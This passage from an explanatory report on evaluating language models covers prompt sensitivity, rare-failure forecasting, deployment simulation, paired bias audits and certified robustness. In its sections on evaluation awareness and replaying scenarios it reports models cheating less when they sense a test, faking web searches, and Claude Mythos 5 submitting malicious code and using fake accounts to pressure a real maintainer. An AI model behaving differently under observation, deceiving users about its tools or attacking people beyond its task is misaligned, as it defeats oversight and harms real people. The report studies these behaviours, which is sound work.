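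Comparisons between models also became more reliable. Among the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that two templates put the models in the same order. For the same four models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. The researchers also report 0.90 for GPQA, but that figure includes three commercial models, which may have been easier to tell apart from the open ones. On MATH, where the traditional software already recognized equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with either method.

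Here too, individual answers change even though the average is stable. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, using one model per benchmark. On 73 per cent of the questions, the answers were either right under all 12 prompt templates or wrong under all 12. On GPQA this was true of only 52 per cent. This is a strict standard, since a single deviating template fails it, and overall agreement was high (κ = 0.81, where 1 is perfect). But if two users word the same hard question differently, one may well get a right answer and the other a wrong one.

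An error that shifts all the answers in the same direction is more serious than one that varies independently between questions, because adding questions does not reduce it. If scores vary between prompt templates with a standard deviation of 28 points, a test that uses a single template has an error of about 28 points, whether it has 200 questions or 200,000. Averaging over 12 randomly chosen templates would reduce the error to about 8 points. If the standard deviation were only 0.5 points, one template would be enough.

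Whether a formatting problem counts as an artefact also depends on how people use the model. If a company's software extracts the answer with a rigid rule, an answer in the wrong format is a failure for that company, even if a human reader would accept it.

Wording can still affect results. Joshi and colleagues report that models that looked perfectly reliable on standard instruction-following prompts often failed when the prompts were paraphrased, reordered or noisy. The templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* were ordinary paraphrases, mostly for questions with short, definite answers. They are a reasonable sample of normal variation, but nobody had searched for the wordings most likely to cause errors.

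### Failures too rare for the test to show

A test can include every ordinary wording and still be too small to reveal a rare failure. Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5 per cent when p ≈ 0.003. The test therefore rules out failure rates above about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but a rate of 0.3 per cent would still produce about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

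If a system completes n trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. To show that failures happen less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure. The trials must be independent and resemble real use. A thousand slight variations on ten scenarios give much weaker evidence than a thousand independent trials.

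Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get more information from each trial by measuring the probability, however small, that a query produces a harmful behaviour, rather than only recording whether one response contains it. For a specific harmful sentence, one forward pass gives the token probabilities needed to calculate this. A query with a probability of 1 per cent would usually look harmless if tried once, but it is far more likely to cause a failure than one with a probability of one in a billion.

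The forecast concerns the most dangerous queries. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, the researchers assume that

−ln Q(n) = C·n^(−α),

where C and α are positive constants. They convert the probabilities into scores, −ln(−ln p), for which extreme value theory predicts a straight line at the upper end if the logarithm of the share of queries above each score is plotted against it. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

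For example, suppose that Q is about 0.03 per cent for 100 queries and 1.8 per cent for 1,000. Then −ln Q falls from about 8 to about 4, so it halves with every tenfold increase in n. It would be 2 for 10,000 queries and 1 for 100,000, which means that the most dangerous query would succeed about 14 per cent of the time among 10,000 queries and 37 per cent among 100,000. A developer could predict this from a test of 1,000 queries in which none succeeded more than about 1.8 per cent of the time.

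Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers, the method correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the most dangerous query would work more than half the time.

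Many small risks can also add up. If query i causes the behaviour with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one case is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)···(1 − pₙ).

If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 per cent. Blocking the few most dangerous queries would barely lower it.

These forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that users do not change their approach after the model refuses. They also assume that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the largest values in the test. If an unusual type of prompt works by a different mechanism, the ten highest scores may not reflect it. The researchers checked their method over at most three orders of magnitude. A developer going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would have to extrapolate over six.

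### Testing on real conversations

Developers can make a test more representative by building it from real user messages. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations. They cut off conversations with an earlier model after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the same graders counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in the new model's real conversations.

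Across 60 comparisons from three releases, the forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others, so even a rough forecast could get a high correlation. Predicting whether each kind will become more or less common is harder. Where direct comparison was possible and the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused problems before, got it right in 7.

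The simulation compared less favourably with a forecast that assumed no change from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the actual rate on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better on average. Its advantage was mainly on kinds whose rates changed substantially, and it was closer on 8 of the 11 that changed at least 1.5-fold.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran the simulation on conversations that users had started with GPT-5.4 itself. This removed the difference between old and new conversations, but most of the largest errors remained. They seem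 to have come from the simulation's software, which generated replies differently from the real service and reproduced some tools poorly. If the simulation had copied the real service's software perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Tools are the hardest part to simulate, because their results depend on files and websites that change. For internal programming work at OpenAI, the researchers had another language model simulate the tools and used a third model to tell real runs from simulated ones. The third model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulating model had no extra help. When the simulating model had access to the original run, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the same as guessing.

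Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations. When the team instead used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. Older conversations are still a usable substitute, at least for the ChatGPT models in the study. Rare failures remain a problem with either source, because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

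### Evaluation awareness

Another advantage of real conversations is that language models are less likely to mistake them for tests, whereas they can often recognize artificial ones. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. It said yes for 99 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from traditional tests and about 5 per cent of those from real or simulated use. In its reasoning, it mostly mentioned obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py.

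Models also raise the possibility, unprompted, that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

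A model could recognize every test and still behave the same way in all of them, which cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls evaluation invariance. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot correct the test results for the model's awareness.

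To measure how evaluation awareness affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness and keep the rest of the situation the same. One method is to alter the model's internal state. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increases when researchers remove evaluation awareness and decreases when they add it. It describes tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This is good evidence that evaluation awareness affects behaviour, although suppressing a feature for suspicious content might also make a model less cautious for reasons unrelated to tests.

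A small change to the prompt may alter an evaluation's result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that offered an easy way to cheat. In some runs the prompt began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With this line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took only a few days and used one obvious trap, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

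In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, which at first seems to contradict the cheating experiment. However, naming the correct purpose of the test changed the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong purpose changed it in the opposite direction. The line in the cheating experiment may have had an effect because it not only mentioned a benchmark but also revealed part of its purpose, which was to measure behaviour. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

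All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest in the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose in their reasoning. For example, an agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence may ignore a warning that it would respect in ordinary work. Developers therefore can't assume that real behaviour will always be worse than test behaviour and simply add a safety margin.

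A model can also use the suspicion that a situation isn't real as an excuse for bad conduct. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, simulated the UK hacking exercise, in which the model's targets had included real people. In the simulation, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct in tests as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

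Repeating a test more times does not correct for evaluation awareness. Suppose a model cheats on 7 per cent of the tasks that it treats as tests and on 34 per cent of all others. If it treats 96 per cent of test tasks as tests but only 5 per cent of real ones, it will cheat on about 8 per cent of test tasks and 33 per cent of real tasks. Running the test 10,000 times would give a very precise estimate of the 8 per cent rate, which is still far below the rate on real tasks. These figures combine results from different experiments and are only illustrative.

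### Chance variation and unrepresentative tests

Even when a tiny change of input can alter a model's whole answer, a finite test can estimate how often a behaviour occurs, because the chance error from variation between runs shrinks as the sample grows. However, such a test often cannot predict the model's exact answer to the next input.

In tests of about 300,000 replies, unrepresentative conditions cause much larger errors than chance does, as the calculator-hacking forecast shows. At the actual rate of 35.2 per 100,000, a sample of 300,000 independent replies would contain about 106 cases, with a standard deviation of about 10. Chance, including all the unpredictability of individual replies, would therefore typically make the estimate wrong by about 10 per cent. The actual forecast was wrong by a factor of 21, mostly because the test environment did not match the real service.

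The environments differed only in technical details, so a small difference did have a large effect, but the sensitivity that defines chaos is sensitivity to the starting state. In the chaotic logistic map, changing the starting state leaves the long-run frequencies unchanged, while changing the parameter r can alter them. At r = 3.83, for example, almost every trajectory settles into a cycle of three values. Replacing one tool with an imitation, or adding a line about a benchmark, is more like changing r. A system can be sensitive or robust to such changes whether or not it is chaotic.

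Chance variation limits an evaluation most when the sample is small or the event is rare. On a test of 30 competition problems, rounding errors alone changed one model's score by several problems. An agent that works for hours may be too expensive to run more than a few times, which is not enough to measure a failure rate of 1 per cent. Even a known failure rate cannot be used to predict which run will fail, which matters if one failure could do irreversible damage.

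For the rarest failures, the two limits make each other worse. To show that a failure occurs less than once in ten million conversations, a developer would need about 30 million representative conversations in which it doesn't occur, and real use changes while the developer collects them. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to OpenAI's own instructions to the models may explain part of this.

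## Testing small input changes with paired prompts

In a paired test, an auditor changes one detail of an input, keeps everything else the same and compares the outputs. This can help identify what caused a failure, which a failure rate does not show. Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. An auditor copies 500 applications, changing only the applicant's name, and finds that the model's recommendation differs in 45 pairs. Some of those 45 might also have differed if the auditor had submitted the same application twice.

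### Setting up the test

The auditor first has to decide which outputs count as the same. When Thinking Machines asked a model about Feynman 1,000 times, two randomly chosen answers were worded differently at least 92 per cent of the time, but they named Feynman's birthplace differently only 1.6 per cent of the time. An increase caused by editing the prompt would be easier to see in the second rate, because the first has little room to rise.

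For job applications, an auditor would naturally compare the recommendations. For open-ended advice, *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) instead compares automatic measures of the language, using paired statistical tests. If another language model judges whether two answers agree, its mistakes add noise, so the auditor needs to use the same judge for every comparison. Defining what counts as a difference in advance also helps, because otherwise the auditor could pick whichever definition gives the largest effect.

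The next step is to measure the noise floor by submitting each original application a second time. Suppose the recommendation differs in 6 per cent of these identical pairs and in 9 per cent of the pairs with a changed name. If the two rates came from independent samples, the gap between them would have a standard error of

√(0.06 × 0.94/500 + 0.09 × 0.91/500) ≈ 0.0166.

The gap of 3 percentage points is then about 1.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 per cent of the time, so the test is inconclusive. With 2,000 pairs and the same two rates, the gap would be about 3.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about once in 3,000 tests.

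However, both rates come from the same applications, so comparing the results application by application can make the test more sensitive. Suppose 20 applications got a different recommendation both in the rerun and after the name change. Then 25 differed only after the name change and 10 only in the rerun. If names had no effect, each of these 35 would have been equally likely to fall in either group, and the difference between the groups would have a standard deviation of √35, or about 5.9. The actual difference of 15 is 2.5 standard deviations. The paired calculation removes the noise that the 20 borderline applications added to both rates.

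Rerunning only the original inputs can hide a real effect. Let p be the probability that the model recommends an applicant under the original name, and q the probability under the new one. Two runs of the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), while an original and a changed run disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If p is 0.5, both expressions equal 0.5 whatever q is, so the comparison would miss even a jump from 0.5 to 1. The remedy is to rerun the changed applications too and subtract the average of the two noise floors:

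p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)².

This difference is zero only if the name leaves the probability unchanged. But because the shift in probability is squared, a shift of 10 percentage points raises the disagreement by only 1 percentage point, so counting changed answers is a weak way to find small effects.

### Net shifts and flips in both directions

Discrimination usually means a shift in one direction, and McNemar's test looks for exactly that. Let b be the number of applicants the model recommends only under the original name, and c the number it recommends only under the new one. The test ignores all the other pairs. If the name makes no difference, each flip is equally likely to go either way, and

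z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

is approximately a standard normal number. If the 45 flips split 23 to 22, z is 0.15. If they split 35 to 10, z is 3.7, and the new names have lowered the recommendation rate by 5 points. The share of changed answers is 9 per cent in both cases.

Random variation between runs flips answers equally often in both directions, so McNemar's test doesn't require a separate noise floor. But the test can miss an effect that helps some applicants and harms equally many others. A woman's name, for example, might help with nursing jobs and hurt with engineering jobs. An auditor therefore needs both the net shift and the total number of flips.

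Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, reported the two directions separately. They gave ten models 352 descriptions of children in an emergency department and asked for an urgency level from 1 to 5, then added one line about the patient's background and asked again. The prompt told the models to ignore such details unless they directly changed the clinical urgency. The table shows how four of these lines changed the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model.

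| Added line | Any change | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable housing | 18.8% | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Housing instability or homelessness | 18.2% | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| Speaks English | 19.0% | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 25.9% | 8.8% | 17.0% |

The two lines about housing changed almost the same share of answers but in opposite directions, so an auditor who looked only at the first column would have concluded that housing made no difference.

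Aljohani and colleagues also measured a noise floor by running each of the ten models five times on the same cases with greedy decoding. Seven models, including the one in the table, gave identical answers each time. Two were consistent on about 98 and 99 per cent of the cases. They excluded the tenth, which was consistent on only 3.7 per cent.

For Qwen2.5-7B, run-to-run noise therefore cannot explain any of the changes. But when the line about speaking English was added, the model also rated 50 cases less urgent and only 17 more urgent (z = 4.0). The model seems unlikely to discriminate against English speakers in particular. A line of unremarkable background may make a case look more routine, but the study had no neutral line to test this. Comparing the two language lines with each other is fairer than comparing either with the unedited case, because both versions then contain an extra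 line. On that comparison, the model assigned higher urgency when the line mentioned the need for an interpreter.

### Neutral edits as a second noise floor

Greedy decoding or a fixed random seed can eliminate variation between runs on identical inputs, but any edit still shifts the logits and can reverse a close choice between tokens. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* The model's most likely next word was "complete", at 14.4 per cent, followed by "significant" at 12.1 per cent, a logit margin of only 0.17. Deleting the word "and" 17 words earlier lowered "complete" to 8.5 per cent and left "significant" at 12.1, which put "significant" ahead. The deletion moved the logit gap by about 0.53, more than ten times the typical effect of rounding in Du and colleagues' experiments on a different model.

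Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, therefore propose a second noise floor, measured with edits that keep the meaning. They changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9 per cent of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer on 14.1 per cent. The difference is about half a standard error, so the experiment gives no evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

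The neutral edit has to be about as large as the edit under test. On one of Yang and colleagues' yes-or-no questions about patient care, the share of changed answers rose from 6 per cent when paraphrases changed 5 per cent of the tokens to 14 per cent when they changed 60 per cent. Swapping a name usually changes only a few tokens, so using a complete rewrite of the application as the neutral edit would set the noise floor too high.

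This second baseline, the effect of a paraphrase, can overturn published conclusions. MedPerturb, a 2025 study that lacked it, reported that gender and writing style influenced medical advice from models more than advice from human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the tests on 100 patient descriptions. They used four kinds of edit, three questions, two Llama models and five statistical measures, for a total of 120 tests. Only 5 showed a larger effect than a paraphrase did, and none of those involved gender. All 5 involved expressive language, such as extra exclamations, in the smaller model and on two of the three questions.

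With ten samples per prompt, the effect of the edit exceeded the rerun noise in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 12 of those 14, it did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing, so measuring only the variation between reruns would not have been enough.

A test with 100 descriptions can miss a real effect. If the noise floor is 10 per cent, an edit would have to change the answer about 11 percentage points more often than a paraphrase does to pass the researchers' strict threshold. Paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly, which raises the noise floor and makes real effects harder to detect. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret a null result as a failure to distinguish the edit from a paraphrase, not as proof that the model is unbiased.

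To check that their method could detect an effect, they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87 per cent of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96 per cent for the larger. Without this check, a null result could mean that the model had failed to register the edit.

Adding more prompt pairs does not make up for the lack of a neutral edit to compare against. *SCOPE* (2026), a dataset for fairness tests, contains 120,640 pairs of prompts. With a sample that large, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, but any edit of the same size might have produced the same difference.

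A high noise floor is itself a problem. If swapping the gender in a prompt changes a patient's diagnosis, the patient has little reason to be reassured that a paraphrase would have changed it too. In that case, the paired test shows that the model's decisions are arbitrary. The company may need to fix that as well, but the remedy is different from the one for discrimination.

### Comparing probabilities instead of single answers

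If an edit lowers the probability of a "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, greedy decoding still gives "yes" for both versions of the prompt. Sampling one answer from each version also reveals little about any one prompt. An auditor would need nearly 400 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 60 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level. If the answer is a single token, the auditor can get both probabilities from one forward pass per version.

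Yang and colleagues compare the two sets of probabilities, P and Q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

½ Σₖ Pₖ log₂(Pₖ/Mₖ) + ½ Σₖ Qₖ log₂(Qₖ/Mₖ),

where k runs over the possible answers and M is the average of P and Q. It is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The shift from 0.95 to 0.85 scores about 0.02. In simulations with a known effect, this measure reliably detected effects of moderate size, while the share of changed answers hardly ever did.

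The divergence has no sign, so for a suspected bias the auditor can instead measure how far the logit gap between two answers moves. Yang and colleagues gave a model 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, asked for each person's profession, and then swapped the gender. With d = +1 for a swap to female and d = −1 for a swap to male, they fitted

Δ = βd + error,

where Δ is the change in the logit of "professor" minus the logit of "nurse". The sample contained equal numbers of swaps in each direction, so any effect that all edits share cancels out.

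For Qwen3-32B, β was about −0.5. If the two answers had been tied, a swap to female would have lowered the probability of "professor" from 50 to 38 per cent. But the gaps between the two answers' logits typically ranged over 15 to 20 points, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. Although the bias was clear in the logits, the gender swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. The bias would matter more if a company ranked candidates by such a score, because a small shift can reverse the order of two candidates with nearly equal scores.

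Even large shifts in the logits may not be significantly larger than those caused by a paraphrase. DiscrimEval, a set of test cases published in 2023, varies a person's gender, race or age in decisions such as loan approvals. Yang and colleagues ran it on two Llama models and found shifts of up to 1 in the log-odds, enough to multiply the odds by 2.7. None of the 14 demographic differences was significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase. They point out that this does not contradict the original study, which tested a different model.

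Answer probabilities are harder to measure when the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because they depend on which reasoning it writes. The auditor therefore has to sample many complete responses and compare how often each answer occurs.

### Hints and single words

Researchers also use paired prompts to test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it mentions what influenced the answer. One method is to add a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option without mentioning the hint, the researchers count the reasoning as unfaithful.

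Noise can produce the same pattern. Suppose that on questions with four options, the hint points to a wrong one, and 12 per cent of answers move to it. Another 4 per cent move to the remaining two options, 2 per cent to each. If the hint has no effect on the moves to the remaining options, about 2 of the 12 percentage points would probably have occurred after any edit of that size. So in about one in six switches to the hinted option, the reasoning left out the hint because the hint had not caused the switch.

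Jiang and colleagues studied the influence of single words by suppressing them inside the model. They first generate a response with greedy decoding, then delete each word of the prompt in turn and measure how much the probability of that response rises or falls. Starting with the most influential word, they ask the model whether the response depends on each word, and stop at the first one for which it answers no. Finally, they set the numbers that attention stores for that word to zero in every layer and have the model write a new response.

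Suppressing one word changed 23.0 per cent of the final answers that Qwen-3.5-4B, a small model, gave to school maths problems. Wrong answers became right on 13.5 per cent of the problems, right answers became wrong on 4.6 per cent, and the other 4.9 per cent changed from one wrong answer to another. By McNemar's test, a split of 13.5 to 4.6 would already be 2 standard errors from an even split with a sample of about 90 problems, so the net improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

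The figure of 23.0 per cent is much harder to interpret. It covers only problems in which the method found a suitable word. The method found one in about 92 per cent of problems for this model, but in only 16 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. It also searched each problem for an especially influential word, so the figure doesn't describe the effect of suppressing a typical one. Jiang and colleagues do not report how many answers change when the same prompt is rerun or when a random word is suppressed.

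Suppressing a random word raised accuracy only from 72.3 to 73.5 per cent, compared with 81.2 per cent for the selected word, so the choice of word matters. But accuracy shows only the net effect, and suppressing a random word could turn many wrong answers right and about as many right answers wrong. The gain from suppressing the selected word fell from 8.9 to 5.5 points when the researchers sampled the responses to 300 problems instead of using greedy decoding.

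Jiang and colleagues conclude that models often deny the influence of words that steer them. The researchers' instructions may have caused some of these denials, because they told the models that common words such as "the" and "and" are almost always filler. In a separate test without that guidance, the models misjudged 11 to 80 per cent of the words whose removal changed the next token. Predicting such a change can require knowing the gap between two nearly tied logits very precisely, so a wrong prediction is weak evidence that a model is concealing anything.

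### Replaying a scenario

A paired test is harder to run on an agent, because two runs can diverge long before the detail under test matters. An auditor can avoid this by starting both from the same saved point in an earlier run.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during the July 2026 hacking exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed this run from just before the model submitted the code. They had the model's software summarise the earlier work, as it normally does in long tasks, and then edited the summary to state or suggest that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the internet.

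Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. This null result is informative because the edits did change the model's answers about the situation. When the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer, after about four edits it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, a large enough drop that a noise floor is hardly necessary.

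Järviniemi and colleagues chose the edits at random and averaged over many combinations, so the result does not depend on the wording of any one sentence. The result still varied with the question asked. When the question was about harm, six of the seven models tested often attacked despite saying that an attack would harm real people. When it was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

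Replays also need fewer runs. Anthropic reported a rate of nine runs in 43 for the original exercise. If an edit halved that rate, an auditor would need about 190 full runs of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. An auditor who replayed from a point where the model almost always attacks could detect a halving with a handful of runs.

However, a replay tests only what happens after its starting point. By then, the summary already describes a plan and a great deal of work towards it. The same 16 statements might have prevented the attack if they had appeared at the beginning. Some models also recognize the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it did so too often.

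### What an outside auditor needs

An outside auditor needs the model to stay the same throughout the test. If the company updates it between the runs of the original and changed inputs, the update can look like an effect of the edit. A fixed model version prevents this. If the company does not offer one, the auditor can at least run originals, reruns and changed inputs in random order, so that an update affects all of them alike. The auditor also has to know whether the service returns a saved answer when a prompt repeats, because that would make the noise floor seem to be zero.

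To reproduce a decision, the auditor needs a log that records the complete prompt, including any hidden instructions from the company, as well as the temperature, seed, software version, processor type and number format. Du and colleagues point out that one copy of a service may run in BF16 and another in FP16, depending on default settings. An auditor who replays a logged decision in the wrong format could get different text and wrongly suspect that the log is false.

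Access to probabilities makes a test far more sensitive, but companies often withhold them. Yang and colleagues name Claude as a model for which their probability measures are unavailable, and Jiang and colleagues could not test closed models because their method changes a model's internal state. Auditors of such models have to take many samples instead. AISI's optstop tool reduces the number of samples by stopping each test once its estimate is precise or stable enough, while continuing those that are still uncertain. Stopping a test as soon as a difference looks significant would be a mistake, because an auditor who checks often enough will eventually see a significant-looking difference by chance.

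For agents, the auditor also needs the complete record of a run. Järviniemi and colleagues had Mythos 5's full written reasoning and could run the model with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Under an agreement with Anthropic, a small number of researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts, and AISI is sharing them with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review. Järviniemi and colleagues did not have detailed information about training. They suspect that training favoured completing tasks over respecting limits, but their evidence is indirect. Editing prompts can show which inputs change a model's behaviour, but not how the model came to respond that way.

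## Guarantees against the worst small input change

A paired test measures the effect of the edits an auditor tries, but an attacker will look for others. Only a bound that covers every small change rules those out. Such a bound gives worst-case predictability for one input and everything within a stated distance of it.

### Why random tests miss harmful changes

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token prompt has about 5 million variants that differ from it in one token. If the model needs one forward pass per decision and the computer runs 1,000 passes per second, a tester could try them all in under an hour and a half and find the exact worst case. But about 1.2 × 10¹³ variants differ in two tokens, and trying those would take nearly 400 years.

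Random sampling can miss many harmful input changes. If a tester tries a million random two-token changes and none causes a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million. At that rate, about 37 million changes could still be harmful.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) explains that an attacker can usually choose a change to a correctly classified image that is so small the image looks the same to a person, but the network misclassifies it. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

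A linear classifier shows why small changes that alter the class are rare among random changes but easy to find. It calculates w·x + b from the list x of pixel values and chooses the class by the sign of the result, so the shortest way to the decision boundary is along w. Suppose the boundary is at distance 1 from a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. A step of length 1 along w reaches the boundary but typically changes each number by only 0.0026, less than one of the 256 usual brightness levels. A random step of the same length typically moves the image only 0.0026 towards the boundary or away from it. Even a random step ten times as long would have to be 39 standard deviations from the average to cross the boundary, so no feasible number of random tests would find one that does.

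In a deep network the boundary is curved, but backpropagation gives the direction in which the logit margin falls fastest. An attacker can take a small step that way, recalculate the direction and repeat. Text is harder to search because tokens are discrete, but small changes can affect the output there too. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, give the example of a sentence that calls an airline's response to delayed flights "thoughtful". A language model is likely to classify it as positive, but may classify it differently if "thoughtful" is changed to "polite".

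The most successful practical defence as of 2019 was adversarial training, in which engineers search for adversarial examples during training and add them to the training data. It often helps, but a network that resists one attack may still be fooled by another. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter point out that stronger attacks later broke many proposed defences. Tests are even less reliable against deliberate sabotage, since Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that triggers planted in a network can be practically impossible to detect.

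### Lipschitz bounds

The Lipschitz constant K of a network over a region is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs in it. The Jacobian at one input gives the greatest stretching at that input, but K must be large enough for the most sensitive input in the region.

A known K gives a certified radius. Suppose the highest logit leads the runner-up by a margin m, and the input moves by a distance r. The list of logits then moves by at most Kr. The margin shrinks fastest if the leader falls and the runner-up rises by Kr/√2 each, which costs √2·Kr in total. The decision therefore cannot change as long as

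r < m/(√2·K).

For a margin of 3 and K = 10, the certified radius is 0.21. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review of the field by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), also gives versions of this formula for other ways of measuring distance.

K is hard to find. The easiest method is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers, which gives a valid upper bound on K, but often one far too high. For fully connected layers with ReLU or tanh, the largest singular value of each weight matrix can serve as the layer's constant.

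*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a network with two hidden units whose output always equals its input. One such network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but each of its two weight matrices has a largest singular value of √2, so multiplying these values gives an upper bound of 2. Ten copies in a row still return x unchanged, so the Lipschitz constant stays at 1, but the bound rises to 1,024.

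The same method would give a uselessly small certified radius for a language model. For Pythia-160M, Farid's figures give a product of about 5 × 10¹³, compared with about a thousand for the whole stack. If these were the Lipschitz constants from input to logits, a margin of 3 would give a certified radius of 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ from the product and 0.002 from the whole stack. Neither figure is a real Lipschitz constant, because both describe average stretching at a few short prompts, and a bound for a whole region would have to be higher.

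Better methods account for how the layers interact. Luo and colleagues describe SeqLip, which allows for consecutive layers stretching different directions the most, and LipSDP, which turns the search for K into a standard type of optimization problem. Another method, CLEVER, estimates K from the gradients at sampled points. This gives a tighter figure but no proof, because the sample may miss the most sensitive point.

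### Attention on unbounded inputs

For a standard transformer, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants may not exist. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that ordinary attention has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

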